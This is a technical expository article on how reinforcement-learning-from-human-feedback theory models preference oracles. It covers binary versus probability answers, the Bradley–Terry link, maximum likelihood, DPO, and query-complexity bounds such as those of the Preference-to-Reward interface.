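# Binary labels or probabilities: how the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback models a preference

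## What is a preference oracle, and what can it return?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) methods train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People use them when nobody can write a reward function that scores the behaviour well, and their best-known application is training large language models. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and many such choices shape which responses the model tends to produce. In robotics and game playing, the person instead compares two trajectories, which are records of the states a system passed through and the actions it took.

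In theoretical work, the system under training is a policy π, a rule that assigns each prompt x a probability distribution over responses. The person is modeled as an oracle, which answers one kind of question and whose workings the algorithm cannot inspect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the general exchange, in which the learner sends a query and the oracle returns a label that gives some information about a reward the learner never observes. The oracle need not be a person. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also counts a scoring model as an oracle, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) introduces its oracle as a proxy for a real-world rater.

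In each round of the protocol in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), the learner picks two policies and runs each once, which yields two trajectories. It can then skip the query or send the pair to the oracle, which returns 1 if the first trajectory is preferable and 0 otherwise. Much of the design effort goes into deciding when to skip.

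Theorists model the judge separately from the learner partly because running a policy takes computation while a comparison takes a person's time, and a bound that combines the two hides how much of that time is needed. The learner's performance is also defined relative to a standard that only the oracle has access to (a hidden reward, or the judge's preferences themselves), so a proof needs an exact statement of how much each answer reveals about that standard, which the choice of oracle provides.

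### The probability behind an answer

The basic quantity is the preference probability P(a ≻ b | x), the chance that response a is preferred to response b for prompt x. The probabilities of the two possible outcomes sum to one, so P(a ≻ b | x) + P(b ≻ a | x) = 1.

A judge either prefers response a or doesn't, but there are two reasons to model the preference as a probability. The first is that judges differ. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines the probability as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to the other, so 0.7 means that 70% of annotators would pick a. The second is that a single judge's choices can vary. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses this interpretation, on the grounds that nobody's choices always match their preferences. The formulas are the same under both interpretations.

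Most theoretical papers go further and tie the probability to a reward function r:

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)).

The link function σ turns a reward difference into a preference probability. It increases with the difference and equals one half at zero, so two equally good responses are each preferred half the time. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1+exp(−z)) as the link. Under this model, a preference probability of 0.7 corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, so comparisons can determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an additive constant.

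The Bradley–Terry model also constrains how the probabilities for different pairs relate. If a beats b with probability 0.7 and b beats c with probability 0.7, the reward differences add up to about 1.69, so a must beat c with probability 0.84. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that real judgements can violate this, most easily when they pool the votes of different groups of people. The general preference model therefore drops the reward function and requires only that the probabilities of a beating b and of b beating a sum to one. It allows c to beat a with probability 0.7 in the example above, which creates a cycle with no best response. The usual target is then a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that no other policy beats with probability above one half. Bradley–Terry is the special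 case in which some reward function reproduces all the probabilities.

A preference oracle defines what the learner receives when it asks for a preference. This is separate from the preference model, which defines where the probabilities come from. Papers combine the two in different ways, and an assumption about one is easy to mistake for an assumption about the other.

### One pair, three oracles

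Take a prompt and two responses with preference probability 0.7.

A sampled-label oracle answers each query with one 0/1 label drawn from a Bernoulli distribution (a weighted coin flip) whose mean is the preference probability. For this pair, the answer is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. Labels are usually independent, so repeating the query draws a new label from the same distribution.

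A probability oracle answers with the preference probability itself. The learner receives the number 0.7, and asking again is pointless.

A deterministic oracle always selects the response with the higher reward. Since 0.7 is above one half, a has the higher reward, so the oracle returns 1 every time.

| Preference probability | Sampled-label oracle | Probability oracle | Deterministic oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
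| 0.51 | 1 with chance 0.51, otherwise 0 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1 with chance 0.70, otherwise 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 with chance 0.99, otherwise 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1 with chance 0.30, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The probability oracle models the same judge as the sampled-label oracle, but it returns the judge's preference probability instead of a label drawn from it. The deterministic oracle models a different judge, whose preference probabilities are all 0 or 1. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this explicit by treating noiseless preferences as another link function, a step function that jumps at a reward difference of zero. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses both kinds of judge. Its deterministic dataset records a 1 whenever the first response has the larger reward. Its noisy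 dataset draws each label from a Bradley–Terry model, which divides the reward difference by a noise scale β before applying the logistic function. As β shrinks towards zero, the noisy judge approaches the deterministic one.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) offers a rough comparison for how noisy a judge with preference probability 0.7 is. It used a simulated judge built from a reward model, and the chance of getting the same label twice for the same query averaged about 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across queries. That chance would be 1 for a deterministic oracle and 0.5 for coin flipping. For a pair with preference probability 0.7, it is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so such a pair is fairly ordinary for that simulator and a little noisier than its average.

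Soft labels fall between a single label and the exact probability. They are numbers between 0 and 1 that estimate the preference probability for one pair. For instance, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) lets an annotator answer 0.5 and requires only that answers match the preference probability on average.

### How papers write the oracle

The notation is a poor guide to which of these oracles a paper uses. Ye and colleagues define theirs as a function into the interval [0,1], which on its own describes a probability oracle. But a query returns y ~ Ber(P(a¹ ≻ a² | x, a¹, a²)), so the learner sees only a binary draw and never the function's value. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the function the range {0,1} and then also draws y from a Bernoulli distribution with that function as its mean. Taken literally, this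 oracle is deterministic, because a Bernoulli variable with mean 0 or 1 always takes the same value. That can't be the intended meaning, because the next definition sets the same function equal to σ of a reward difference, which lies strictly between 0 and 1 for any finite rewards. Chenlu Ye and Tong Zhang co-wrote both papers, so the difference in notation doesn't reflect a dispute about how judges behave. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) omits the function and specifies only the draw, o ~ Ber(σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))) for trajectories τ₁ and τ₂. In all three papers, a query gives the learner one bit.

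Other variants can be confusing too. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) defines the preference probability as the expected value of the oracle's answer, which describes the same sampled-label oracle but starts from the label instead of the probability. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write the label as an indicator, 1(τ ≻ τ′), where the event is a random choice by the judge. Aouad and colleagues write their deterministic label as a similar indicator, 1{Rᵢ > Rⱼ}, but here the event is a fixed fact about two rewards. In Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, a misprint assigns y = 0 to both outcomes, but the formal definition just after it, y ~ Ber(P(a¹ ≻ a² | x, a¹, a²)), shows that y = 1 means the first response wins.

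The reliable check is to skip the definition and look at what enters the algorithm's update. Ye and colleagues fit their preference model by maximising a sum over the data of

y log P(x, a¹, a²) + (1 − y) log P(x, a², a¹).

Here the judge returns only y, which is 0 or 1, so this is a sampled-label result whatever values P can take. Zhao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues all use a likelihood of the same form.

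Compare the update in Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. They collect the preference probabilities for all pairs of responses in a matrix 𝒫 and move the policy's parameters θ by

θ ← (1 − ηβ) θ + ηβ (θ_ref + 𝒫π/β),

where η is a step size, β the strength of a penalty and θ_ref the parameters of a reference policy. The product 𝒫π lists, for every response, the exact probability that it beats a response drawn from the current policy π. No finite number of coin flips supplies that, so the update needs a probability oracle. Zhou and colleagues then add a noise term to 𝒫π to cover the practical case in which the learner has to estimate it, and their guarantee changes accordingly: the policy still converges at the same rate, but to within an error that grows with the variance of the noise.

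Some oracles are easy to misclassify. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues sends the same pair to the oracle m times and uses the average answer in its reward estimate. That average may be a fraction such as 0.68, but this is still a sampled-label oracle, because the learner needed m queries to get the fraction. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, by Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), an update contains the term ½ − p, where p looks like a probability but is a 0/1 draw. The paper's convergence theorem has one case for such draws and another labelled "deterministic". In the second case the judge is as uncertain as before, but the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy, is exact. An exact gradient averages over every label the judge might give, so computing it requires the preference probabilities. The convergence rates in *The Crucial Role of Samplers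 in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, by Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), hold for exact gradients, so they also require a probability oracle. "Deterministic" in an optimisation theorem can thus mean that the oracle returns probabilities, whereas a deterministic judge always gives the same label for the same pair.

A study can use probabilities to evaluate a system without using them to train it. In the experiments in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, the learner has a sampled-label oracle because it trains on sampled binary labels. The experiments use the simulator's probabilities only to assess the finished system, which makes the score less random.

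### What the theorems count

Sample complexity is the number of interactions or data points a learner needs to reach a policy within ε of the best. Query complexity is the number of calls to the preference oracle, counted separately from interactions with the environment. Wang and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote, and their main theorem depends on it. The theorem shows that their method needs no more interactions than an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that sees rewards, with the number of queries bounded separately. Tiapkin and colleagues, however, use "sample complexity" for the number of oracle queries. When every data point is a labelled pair, as in most work on language models, the two counts are the same up to a constant.

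Regret suits a learner whose mistakes cost something along the way. It is the total shortfall, over T rounds, of the policies played against the best policy. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues run two policies per round and charge for both:

R(T) = ½ Σₜ (2V⋆ − V(πₜ) − V(π′ₜ)),

where V is the expected reward of a policy and V⋆ the highest achievable value. If the best policy earns 1 and the learner runs policies worth 0.9 and 0.7, the round adds 0.2. Wu and colleagues charge only for the policy they are training, because the comparison response comes from a fixed reference policy, so regret figures from the two papers don't measure quite the same thing.

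The slope bound α is the smallest slope of the link function σ over the possible reward differences. The smaller it is, the more an error in a probability can distort the reward inferred from it. For the logistic link, the slope at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). At a preference probability of 0.7 the slope is 0.21, so an error of 0.001 in the probability becomes an error of about 0.005 in the reward difference. At a reward difference of 5, the preference probability is 0.993 and the slope is 0.0066, so the same error becomes roughly 0.15. The reward difference is therefore hard to estimate for pairs on which almost everyone agrees. If reward differences can be as large as H, α shrinks roughly like exp(−H), which explains the factor e^B in the sample sizes of Zhao and colleagues, where B is their bound on rewards. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead use the largest value of 1/σ′, which they call κ.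 A large κ, like a small α in the notation of Wang and colleagues, means that errors in the probability can distort the inferred reward more.

The eluder dimension measures how many informative queries a function class can require before its values elsewhere are determined. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the earlier values never settle the next one. Formally, for each input xᵢ, two functions f and f′ in the class nearly agree on all earlier inputs, with √(Σ_{j<i} (f(xⱼ) − f′(xⱼ))²) ≤ ε′, yet differ by at least ε′ at xᵢ. If rewards are linear in a set of features, the dimension is about the number of features, since that many well-chosen inputs fix the whole function. If exactly one of N responses is good and nothing links them, the dimension is about N, because ruling out one response reveals almost nothing about the rest. Wang and colleagues' bound on oracle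 queries grows like d²/(α²g²), where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class and g is the reward error that the underlying algorithm tolerates. For a logistic link, letting reward differences range up to 5 instead of 1 raises the factor 1/α² from about 26 to about 22,600. The eluder dimension and the link factor can also interact. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) proposes a locally sensitive eluder dimension because the usual global one brings an unfavourable dependence on κ.

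KL regularisation is a penalty for moving the policy away from a reference policy π₀, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the two. The learner maximises

E[ r(x,a) − (1/η) log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) ],

and the best policy has a closed form, π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) exp(η r(x,a)). A large η means a weak penalty. (Aouad and colleagues impose a fixed budget on the divergence instead.) For the pair with preference probability 0.7 under Bradley–Terry, and a reference policy that produces only these two responses and each equally often, the best regularised policy at η = 1 picks a 70% of the time. At η = 5 it picks a about 98.6% of the time, and with no penalty it always does.

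This penalty changes the rates in the theorems independently of the oracle. Wu and colleagues show that this happens because, with rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response a probability within a factor e^η of the reference policy's, so data from the reference policy is always somewhat relevant. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) uses the same boundedness to prove a regret bound for the general preference model that doesn't contain the eluder dimension but does contain a factor e^{3η}. Zhao and colleagues prove that for small ε, and with good coverage by the reference policy, on the order of 1/ε labelled pairs are enough, where earlier analyses of the same regularised problem gave 1/ε², even though the learner gets one random bit per query in both cases.

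## How does a learner turn 0/1 labels into rewards?

A sampled-label oracle returns one bit per query, but most training methods need an estimate of how much better one response is than another. A learner can estimate rewards from these bits in two standard ways. In maximum likelihood estimation, it collects labels on many different pairs and chooses the reward function that makes those labels most probable. Alternatively, it queries the same pair many times, averages the labels to estimate the preference probability, and inverts the link function to get the reward difference. Both methods require a known link function. Wang and colleagues show that the best policy can be impossible to identify even when the link function is known to be one of two candidates.

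### Maximum likelihood

Theorists usually study this estimator with a linear reward, r(x,a) = θᵀφ(x,a), where φ(x,a) is a known vector of d features for prompt x and response a, and θ is an unknown weight vector. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) motivates this setup with a language model whose last layer has been removed. The remaining layers compute φ, and θ is a new last layer fitted to people's comparisons. In practice, developers often keep training φ as well, but theorists treat it as fixed.

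For the i-th labelled pair, let uᵢ = φ(xᵢ,aᵢ) − φ(xᵢ,bᵢ) be the difference between the features of the two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model the preference probability is pᵢ = σ(θᵀuᵢ), and the log-likelihood of n independent labels is

ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ].

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Since the logistic function has slope σ(1 − σ), the gradient simplifies to

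∇ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) uᵢ.

Each label pushes the weights along u by the label minus the predicted probability that it is 1. If the current weights predict 0.7, a label of 1 contributes 0.3u and a label of 0 contributes −0.7u. When the true probability is also 0.7, these contributions average to zero (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7), so the estimate has no systematic tendency to move.

Differentiating once more gives

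−∇²ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) uᵢuᵢᵀ.

This matrix is the Fisher information. It measures how sharply the likelihood peaks, and therefore how precisely the labels determine θ. Each label adds p(1 − p) times the outer product uuᵀ. This term does not contain the label y, so the information depends on which pair the learner asks about and not on which response wins.

Because of the outer product, a comparison is informative only along u. For example, comparing two equally polite responses gives no information about the weight on politeness. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for an evenly matched pair. At a preference probability of 0.993, a label carries about 1/38 as much information as a label on an evenly matched pair with the same u.

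Annotators sometimes rank K responses instead of comparing two. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, and split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs so that the same likelihood applied. These labels aren't independent, since ranking a above b and b above c implies a above c. Zhu and colleagues show that the estimate from these pairs still converges to the right θ, but that maximizing the likelihood of the whole ranking gives an estimate with lower variance in large samples.

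### How many labels does one reward difference take?

If the learner asks about a single pair m times and a fraction p̂ of the labels favour a, the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward difference is ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)), the inverse link applied to the average label. Maximum likelihood and repeated querying are therefore the same method for one pair. They differ only when the learner pools labels from different pairs through a shared θ.

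The m labels carry total information m·p(1 − p), so the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(m·p(1 − p)). Averaging the labels leads to the same result. The average p̂ has variance p(1 − p)/m and the inverse link has slope 1/(p(1 − p)), so the variance of the estimated difference is about the variance of p̂ times the squared slope, or 1/(m·p(1 − p)). A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires about m = 100/(p(1 − p)) labels.

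| True reward difference | Preference probability | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 | Expected labels favouring the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.881 | about 950 | about 114 |
| 5 | 0.993 | about 15,000 | about 100 |

The last column explains the growth. The squared standard error of the log-odds is roughly one over the number of labels for a plus one over the number of labels for b. When a nearly always wins, the first term is negligible, and the precision depends on how many times the judge picks b. About 100 labels for b are enough to estimate how often the judge picks it to within 10%, which is an error of about 0.1 in the log-odds. At a reward difference of 5, the judge picks b only about once in 150 queries.

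With a small sample, the average can also be exactly 1, and the inverse link then returns infinity. If the learner asks about this pair 100 times, there is a 51% chance that every label favours a. Methods that invert an average therefore need to cap the result.

### What a fixed dataset guarantees

In the offline setting, someone hands the learner n labelled pairs and no further queries are possible. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

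‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(α²n) + λB² ).

Here θ* is the true weight vector, B bounds its length, C is a universal constant, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. Σ is the average of uᵢuᵢᵀ over the data, and ‖v‖_M means √(vᵀMv). The norm gives most weight to directions that appear often in the dataset's comparisons, so the bound guarantees little about directions that rarely appear.

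The reward range determines the slope bound α, which Zhu and colleagues call γ. If feature vectors have length at most L, rewards lie between −LB and LB, so reward differences can reach 2LB. The paper's statement of the result evaluates the slope at LB, but the proof uses 2LB, which is correct. With rewards between −2.5 and 2.5, the slope is 0.070 at LB and 0.0066 at 2LB, and the implied sample size is about 110 times larger at 2LB.

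A good estimate in this norm does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct four responses with features (1,1,0), (1,0,0), (0,0,0) and (0,1,0), whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The dataset compares the first two responses n − 1 times and the second with the third only once. With probability 0.27, the label from that single comparison wrongly favours the second response. The estimated weight on the first feature is then positive, although the true weight is −1, and a learner that chooses by this estimate picks one of the two worst responses. More labels on the first pair can't correct the mistake, because those two responses have the same value of the first feature. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is.

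Their remedy is pessimism. The learner forms the set of all weight vectors within the error bound above, scores each policy by its value under the least favourable vector in the set, and picks the policy with the best score. Its shortfall against the best policy π* is at most

C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(α²n) + λB² ) · ‖(Σ+λI)^(−1/2) E[φ(x,π*(x)) − v]‖₂.

The last factor, which measures coverage, is large when the dataset contains few comparisons along the features of the responses that π* would choose. The learner can choose any reference vector v, because subtracting the same vector from all features changes no comparison. In the four-response example, the n − 1 comparisons of the first pair cover exactly the feature that the best response has, so the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks like 1/√n.

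Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order Λ√(d/n) on every problem whose coverage factor is at most Λ. This matches the upper bound in d, n and coverage, so they call the pessimistic estimator optimal up to constant factors. But those constants include 1/α, which doesn't appear in the lower bound. The hard problems in the proof have rewards so close together that no preference probability in the data exceeds about 0.56. The proof therefore shows how the number of features affects the difficulty, but leaves open how much harder a wide reward range must make the problem.

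The same gap also appears in the later *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which compares two ways to use the labels. The first fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and then finds the best KL-regularised policy for it. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model. The best regularised policy has a closed form, which implies that r(x,a) equals β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) plus a constant for each prompt, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and fits the policy directly, so it is also a maximum likelihood method for 0/1 labels.

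For linear rewards with d_R features, log-linear policies with d_P features and exact optimisation, Nika and colleagues give these bounds on the shortfall, leaving out logarithms, small regularisation terms and a term for the effect of the KL penalty:

- reward model, then policy: Λ_R √(d_R/(α²n))
- DPO: Λ_P d_P/(βn)

Λ_R and Λ_P measure coverage. The paper states both results as matching upper and lower bounds. For the reward-model route, however, the lower bound comes from Zhu and colleagues and contains no α, so the paper does not prove that the dependence on α is necessary. That dependence may also overstate the difficulty. The paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no true preference probability is above 0.73 and the slope at the true reward differences is never below 0.197. But it computes α as 1/(2 + exp(−2F) + exp(2F)), where F is a bound on the length of the weight vector. With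 F = 3, α is 0.0025, about 80 times smaller than the smallest slope in the true model.

With a fixed KL penalty, DPO's bound falls like 1/n, faster than the reward model's 1/√n. But a learner that wants the highest true reward has to weaken the penalty as data accumulate. Nika and colleagues find that the best penalty weight β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n), which makes DPO's bound √(d_P/n) as well. Both bounds then fall like 1/√n, so the comparison depends on their dimensions and favours the reward model when the reward is simpler than the policy.

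With a fixed penalty, the difference in rates probably comes from the proof. The proof for the reward-model route multiplies two differences, one between the true and estimated rewards and one between the policies that are optimal for them. Both differences shrink as the estimate improves, but the proof uses only the shrinking of the first. Zhao and colleagues show that order 1/ε labels can suffice under KL regularisation, which also suggests that fitting a reward model need not be slower.

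DPO has a clearer advantage when no linear function matches the true reward. If the best linear fit is off by up to ε_app, the reward-model bound gains a constant 2ε_app that more data cannot remove. Nika and colleagues show that reducing β as n grows makes the corresponding term for DPO shrink to zero, provided that the best log-linear policy stays within a bounded KL divergence of the optimal regularised policy.

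### Repeated querying: the Preference-to-Reward interface

The Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) of Wang and colleagues is meant for a learner that can ask a judge questions as it explores. P2R turns the judge's answers into numerical rewards for trajectories, so the learner can use one of the many existing reinforcement learning algorithms that take such rewards. The algorithm has to be robust, meaning it still finds a policy within ε of the best when every reward is off by up to g(ε). For problems with finitely many states and actions, any algorithm with a sample-complexity guarantee tolerates errors of order ε/H, where H is the number of steps in a trajectory.

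P2R works as follows:

1. Start with a set 𝓑 that contains every candidate reward function. Run a random policy once to obtain a reference trajectory τ₀.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, check the stored answers. If τ is there, return its stored value.
3. Otherwise, check how far the candidates in 𝓑 disagree about r(τ) − r(τ₀). If the largest disagreement is below 2ε₀, return the value given by any one of them, store it, and leave the judge alone.
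4. If the disagreement is larger, ask the judge to compare τ with τ₀ m times, and let ō be the average label.
5. Set r̂ to the number x between −H and H for which σ(x) is closest to ō, and store it.
6. Remove from 𝓑 every candidate whose squared errors on the queried trajectories add up to more than ε₀²/4.
7. Return r̂.

P2R returns rewards relative to τ₀. This shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. τ₀ has to be a trajectory that the system produced, because Wang and colleagues don't want to assume that people can judge artificial ones, such as random pixels. Restricting x to [−H, H] in step 5 handles averages of exactly 0 or 1.

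The settings are ε₀ = g(ε)/2 and m of order d ln(d/δ)/(α²ε₀²), where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class. The factor of d in m comes from step 6, which must never remove the true reward function. That function's squared errors on up to d queried trajectories must therefore total less than ε₀²/4. The proof ensures this by estimating each reward difference to within ε₀/(4√d), and dividing the permitted error by √d multiplies the number of labels by d.

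The eluder dimension also limits how often P2R reaches step 4. Each time it does, two surviving candidates disagree by at least 2ε₀ about the new trajectory, so at least one of them is wrong there by ε₀ or more, although it was nearly right on all earlier queried trajectories. That can happen at most d times. With d trajectories and m labels for each, the total comes to the query bound from the previous section,

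Õ( d²/(α² g(ε)²) ),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. (An oracle that returned exact probabilities would make m equal to 1.)

The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of trajectories the algorithm collects, as it would if the algorithm asked the judge about every trajectory. Another alternative is to learn the whole reward function in advance. Without a good existing dataset, this requires first exploring the environment thoroughly enough to find the trajectories that matter, which can take more interactions than the learning itself.

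The query count can still be large. With S states, A actions and comparisons of single actions, Wang and colleagues obtain bounds of Õ(H³SA/ε²) episodes of interaction and Õ(H²S²A²/(α²ε²)) queries. The query bound is SA/(Hα²) times the episode bound, or 1,000 times for 100 state-action pairs, 10 steps and α = 0.1.

Rankings could reduce the number of queries. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, comparisons of disjoint pairs within one ranking are independent. The learner could therefore put many copies of τ and τ₀ into a single ranking query and extract about K/2 independent labels from it. Wang and colleagues prove that this cuts the number of queries by a factor of up to K, but they doubt that it would work with people, because a person who sees several copies of the same two items is unlikely to rank each pair of copies independently. One person's answers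 to the same question asked m times may not be independent either.

### Why the bound contains 1/α²

The factor 1/α² comes from step 5, where P2R converts an average label into a reward. Wang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that the average of m independent labels is likely to be within order 1/√m of its mean, whatever the mean is. An error of that size in the probability can become an error of order 1/(α√m) in the reward, so estimating the reward to accuracy ε′ takes order 1/(α²ε′²) labels.

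That argument combines two worst cases that never occur together. The labels vary most when the preference probability is one half, but there the link is at its steepest and an error in the probability does the least damage. The link is flattest for lopsided pairs, where the labels hardly vary. Under Bradley–Terry the variance of a label, p(1 − p), is equal to the slope σ′ at that pair. The squared error of the estimated reward difference is therefore about σ′/(mσ′²) = 1/(mσ′), which is at most 1/(mα). (For other link functions it is p(1 − p)/(mσ′²), and the cancellation is not exact.)

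Suppose that reward differences range up to 5 and the learner wants to estimate each one to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. With the constants in the proof, this takes 4 ln(40)/(0.2²α²) labels, or about 8.3 million, for every pair. A standard error of 0.1 gives about the same assurance, and by the earlier calculation it takes only 15,000 labels for a pair with a reward difference of 5 and 400 for an evenly matched pair.

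Bernstein's inequality closes most of this gap because it accounts for the variance. For the logistic link and errors ε′ below 1, order 1/(αε′²) labels are enough up to logarithms, because the slope hardly changes over such a short distance. Using this in the P2R proof would lower the query bound to Õ(d²/(α g(ε)²)). This bound is derived from the proof of Wang and colleagues, who don't state it as a theorem but do conjecture that a local slope could replace α. Under Bradley–Terry, the bound would still grow exponentially with the reward range, but as e^H instead of e^(2H).

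The offline analysis has the same weakness. To bound the gradient of the likelihood, Zhu and colleagues use only |yᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ 1, and then divide by a curvature that may be as small as α. But yᵢ − pᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is also the weight of that pair in the Fisher information. Because the two are equal, the covariance of the estimate approaches the inverse of the Fisher information in large samples, as Zhu and colleagues prove in their treatment of rankings. The expected squared error in the norm of Σ is then at most about d/(αn), compared with d/(α²n) in the finite-sample bound.

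### P-OMLE: one label per trajectory

P2R needs repeated queries because it treats the reinforcement learning algorithm as a black box that accepts only numbers. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was wasteful, so they also modified the internals of one algorithm, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), which learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. Their version, P-OMLE, also learns the reward function, directly from the likelihood of the labels.

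P-OMLE keeps a set of candidates, each consisting of a reward function and a model of the environment. In every iteration, it finds the policy and candidate that together predict the largest advantage over τ₀. It uses the advantage rather than the reward because comparisons can't determine the constant by which the two differ. It then runs the policy, asks the judge to compare the resulting trajectory with τ₀ once, and collects further trajectories to improve the environment model. It drops every candidate whose log-likelihood, for either the labels or the observed transitions, falls more than a fixed margin below the best. When a candidate predicts too large an advantage, the learner acts on that prediction and gets labels that contradict it.

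The number of queries is at most

Õ( H²d_𝒫|Π|² ln|𝒫|/ε² + H²d ln|𝓡|/(α²ε²) ),

where 𝓡 is the class of reward functions, 𝒫 the class of environment models, d_𝒫 a measure of the complexity of 𝒫 and |Π| the number of exploration policies per iteration. P2R combined with OMLE needs Õ(d_𝓡d²/(α²ε²)) queries, where d_𝓡 is the eluder dimension before the learner allows for an unknown constant in the reward. Wang and colleagues describe the change as an improvement from cubic to linear in the dimension. For linear rewards it is a little less than that. A fine grid of linear functions with d weights has a logarithmic size of about d, so ln|𝓡| contributes another factor of d and the growth is closer to quadratic.

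The first term of the bound arises because P-OMLE queries the judge in every iteration, so the number of labels also grows with the difficulty of learning the environment. P2R avoids this term and can therefore need fewer labels when the environment is complicated and the reward is simple. Both bounds contain the factor 1/α². In P-OMLE it arises because the likelihood controls errors in the predicted probabilities, and the proof uses the smallest slope to convert these into errors in reward.

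### Using the estimates without a reward model

A learner can also invert the link without building a reward function. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, use the labels only to find out whether a small change to the current policy improves it. They wanted a method that works when actions have random consequences, which the derivation of DPO doesn't cover.

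The policy has parameters θ, and d is now the number of those parameters. In each iteration the learner picks a random direction v of length 1 and forms a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is small. It runs both policies N times, which gives N pairs of trajectories, and asks M people to compare each pair. For the n-th pair it averages the M labels, moves the average into the interval [Δ, 1 − Δ] if it falls outside, and calls the result p̂ₙ. The estimated gradient is

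ĝ = (d/μ) · (1/N) Σₙ σ⁻¹(p̂ₙ) · v,

and the learner takes a step in that direction. "Zeroth-order" means that the method uses only differences in value and never a derivative. With Δ equal to the preference probability at a reward difference of −H, trimming the average has the same effect as the restriction to [−H, H] in P2R.

The learner has to average over several raters before inverting the link, because the inverse link is curved. Suppose a pair has preference probability 0.7 and H = 5. With one rater (M = 1), the average is always 0 or 1, which trimming and inverting turn into −5 or 5, so the expected estimate is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2. The true reward difference is 0.85. Averaging the estimates from a million such pairs still gives a value very close to 2, so sampling more trajectories can't replace asking more raters about each pair. With M = 20, the bias is only about 0.05.

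This trade-off is visible in the convergence theorem. After T iterations, the expected squared length of the gradient at a randomly chosen iterate is

O( Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N ).

The first term is the error of the gradient method itself. The second comes from estimating preference probabilities with M labels, and the third from estimating the value of a policy with N trajectories. Zhang and Ying also analyse a variant that changes only some of the parameters in each iteration and has the same rate.

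The guarantee is weaker than that of P2R or P-OMLE. A small gradient means that no small change would improve the policy much, but a very different policy might still be far better. The bound on the number of labels is also large. Making each term of order ε takes about Hd/ε iterations, H²d³/ε² pairs per iteration and d⁴/ε² labels per pair, or H³d⁸/ε⁵ labels in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is too large to be useful for a language model with billions of parameters, though the algorithm may need far fewer labels in practice.

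The formula also omits the slope of the link. Zhang and Ying assume that σ⁻¹ changes by at most L times the change in its argument on [Δ, 1 − Δ], so L corresponds to 1/α, and they treat L as a constant. Under Bradley–Terry, L grows exponentially with H, from about 150 when H is 5 to about 5 × 10⁸ when H is 20. The rate is polynomial in H only for links whose L doesn't grow this way.

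## What would change if the oracle returned the exact probability?

Most of the labels counted in the previous section go into estimating a single number, the preference probability of one pair. A probability oracle supplies that number in one answer. If the learner knows the link function, and the link is strictly increasing, inverting it gives the reward difference exactly:

r(x,a) − r(x,b) = σ⁻¹(P(a ≻ b | x)).

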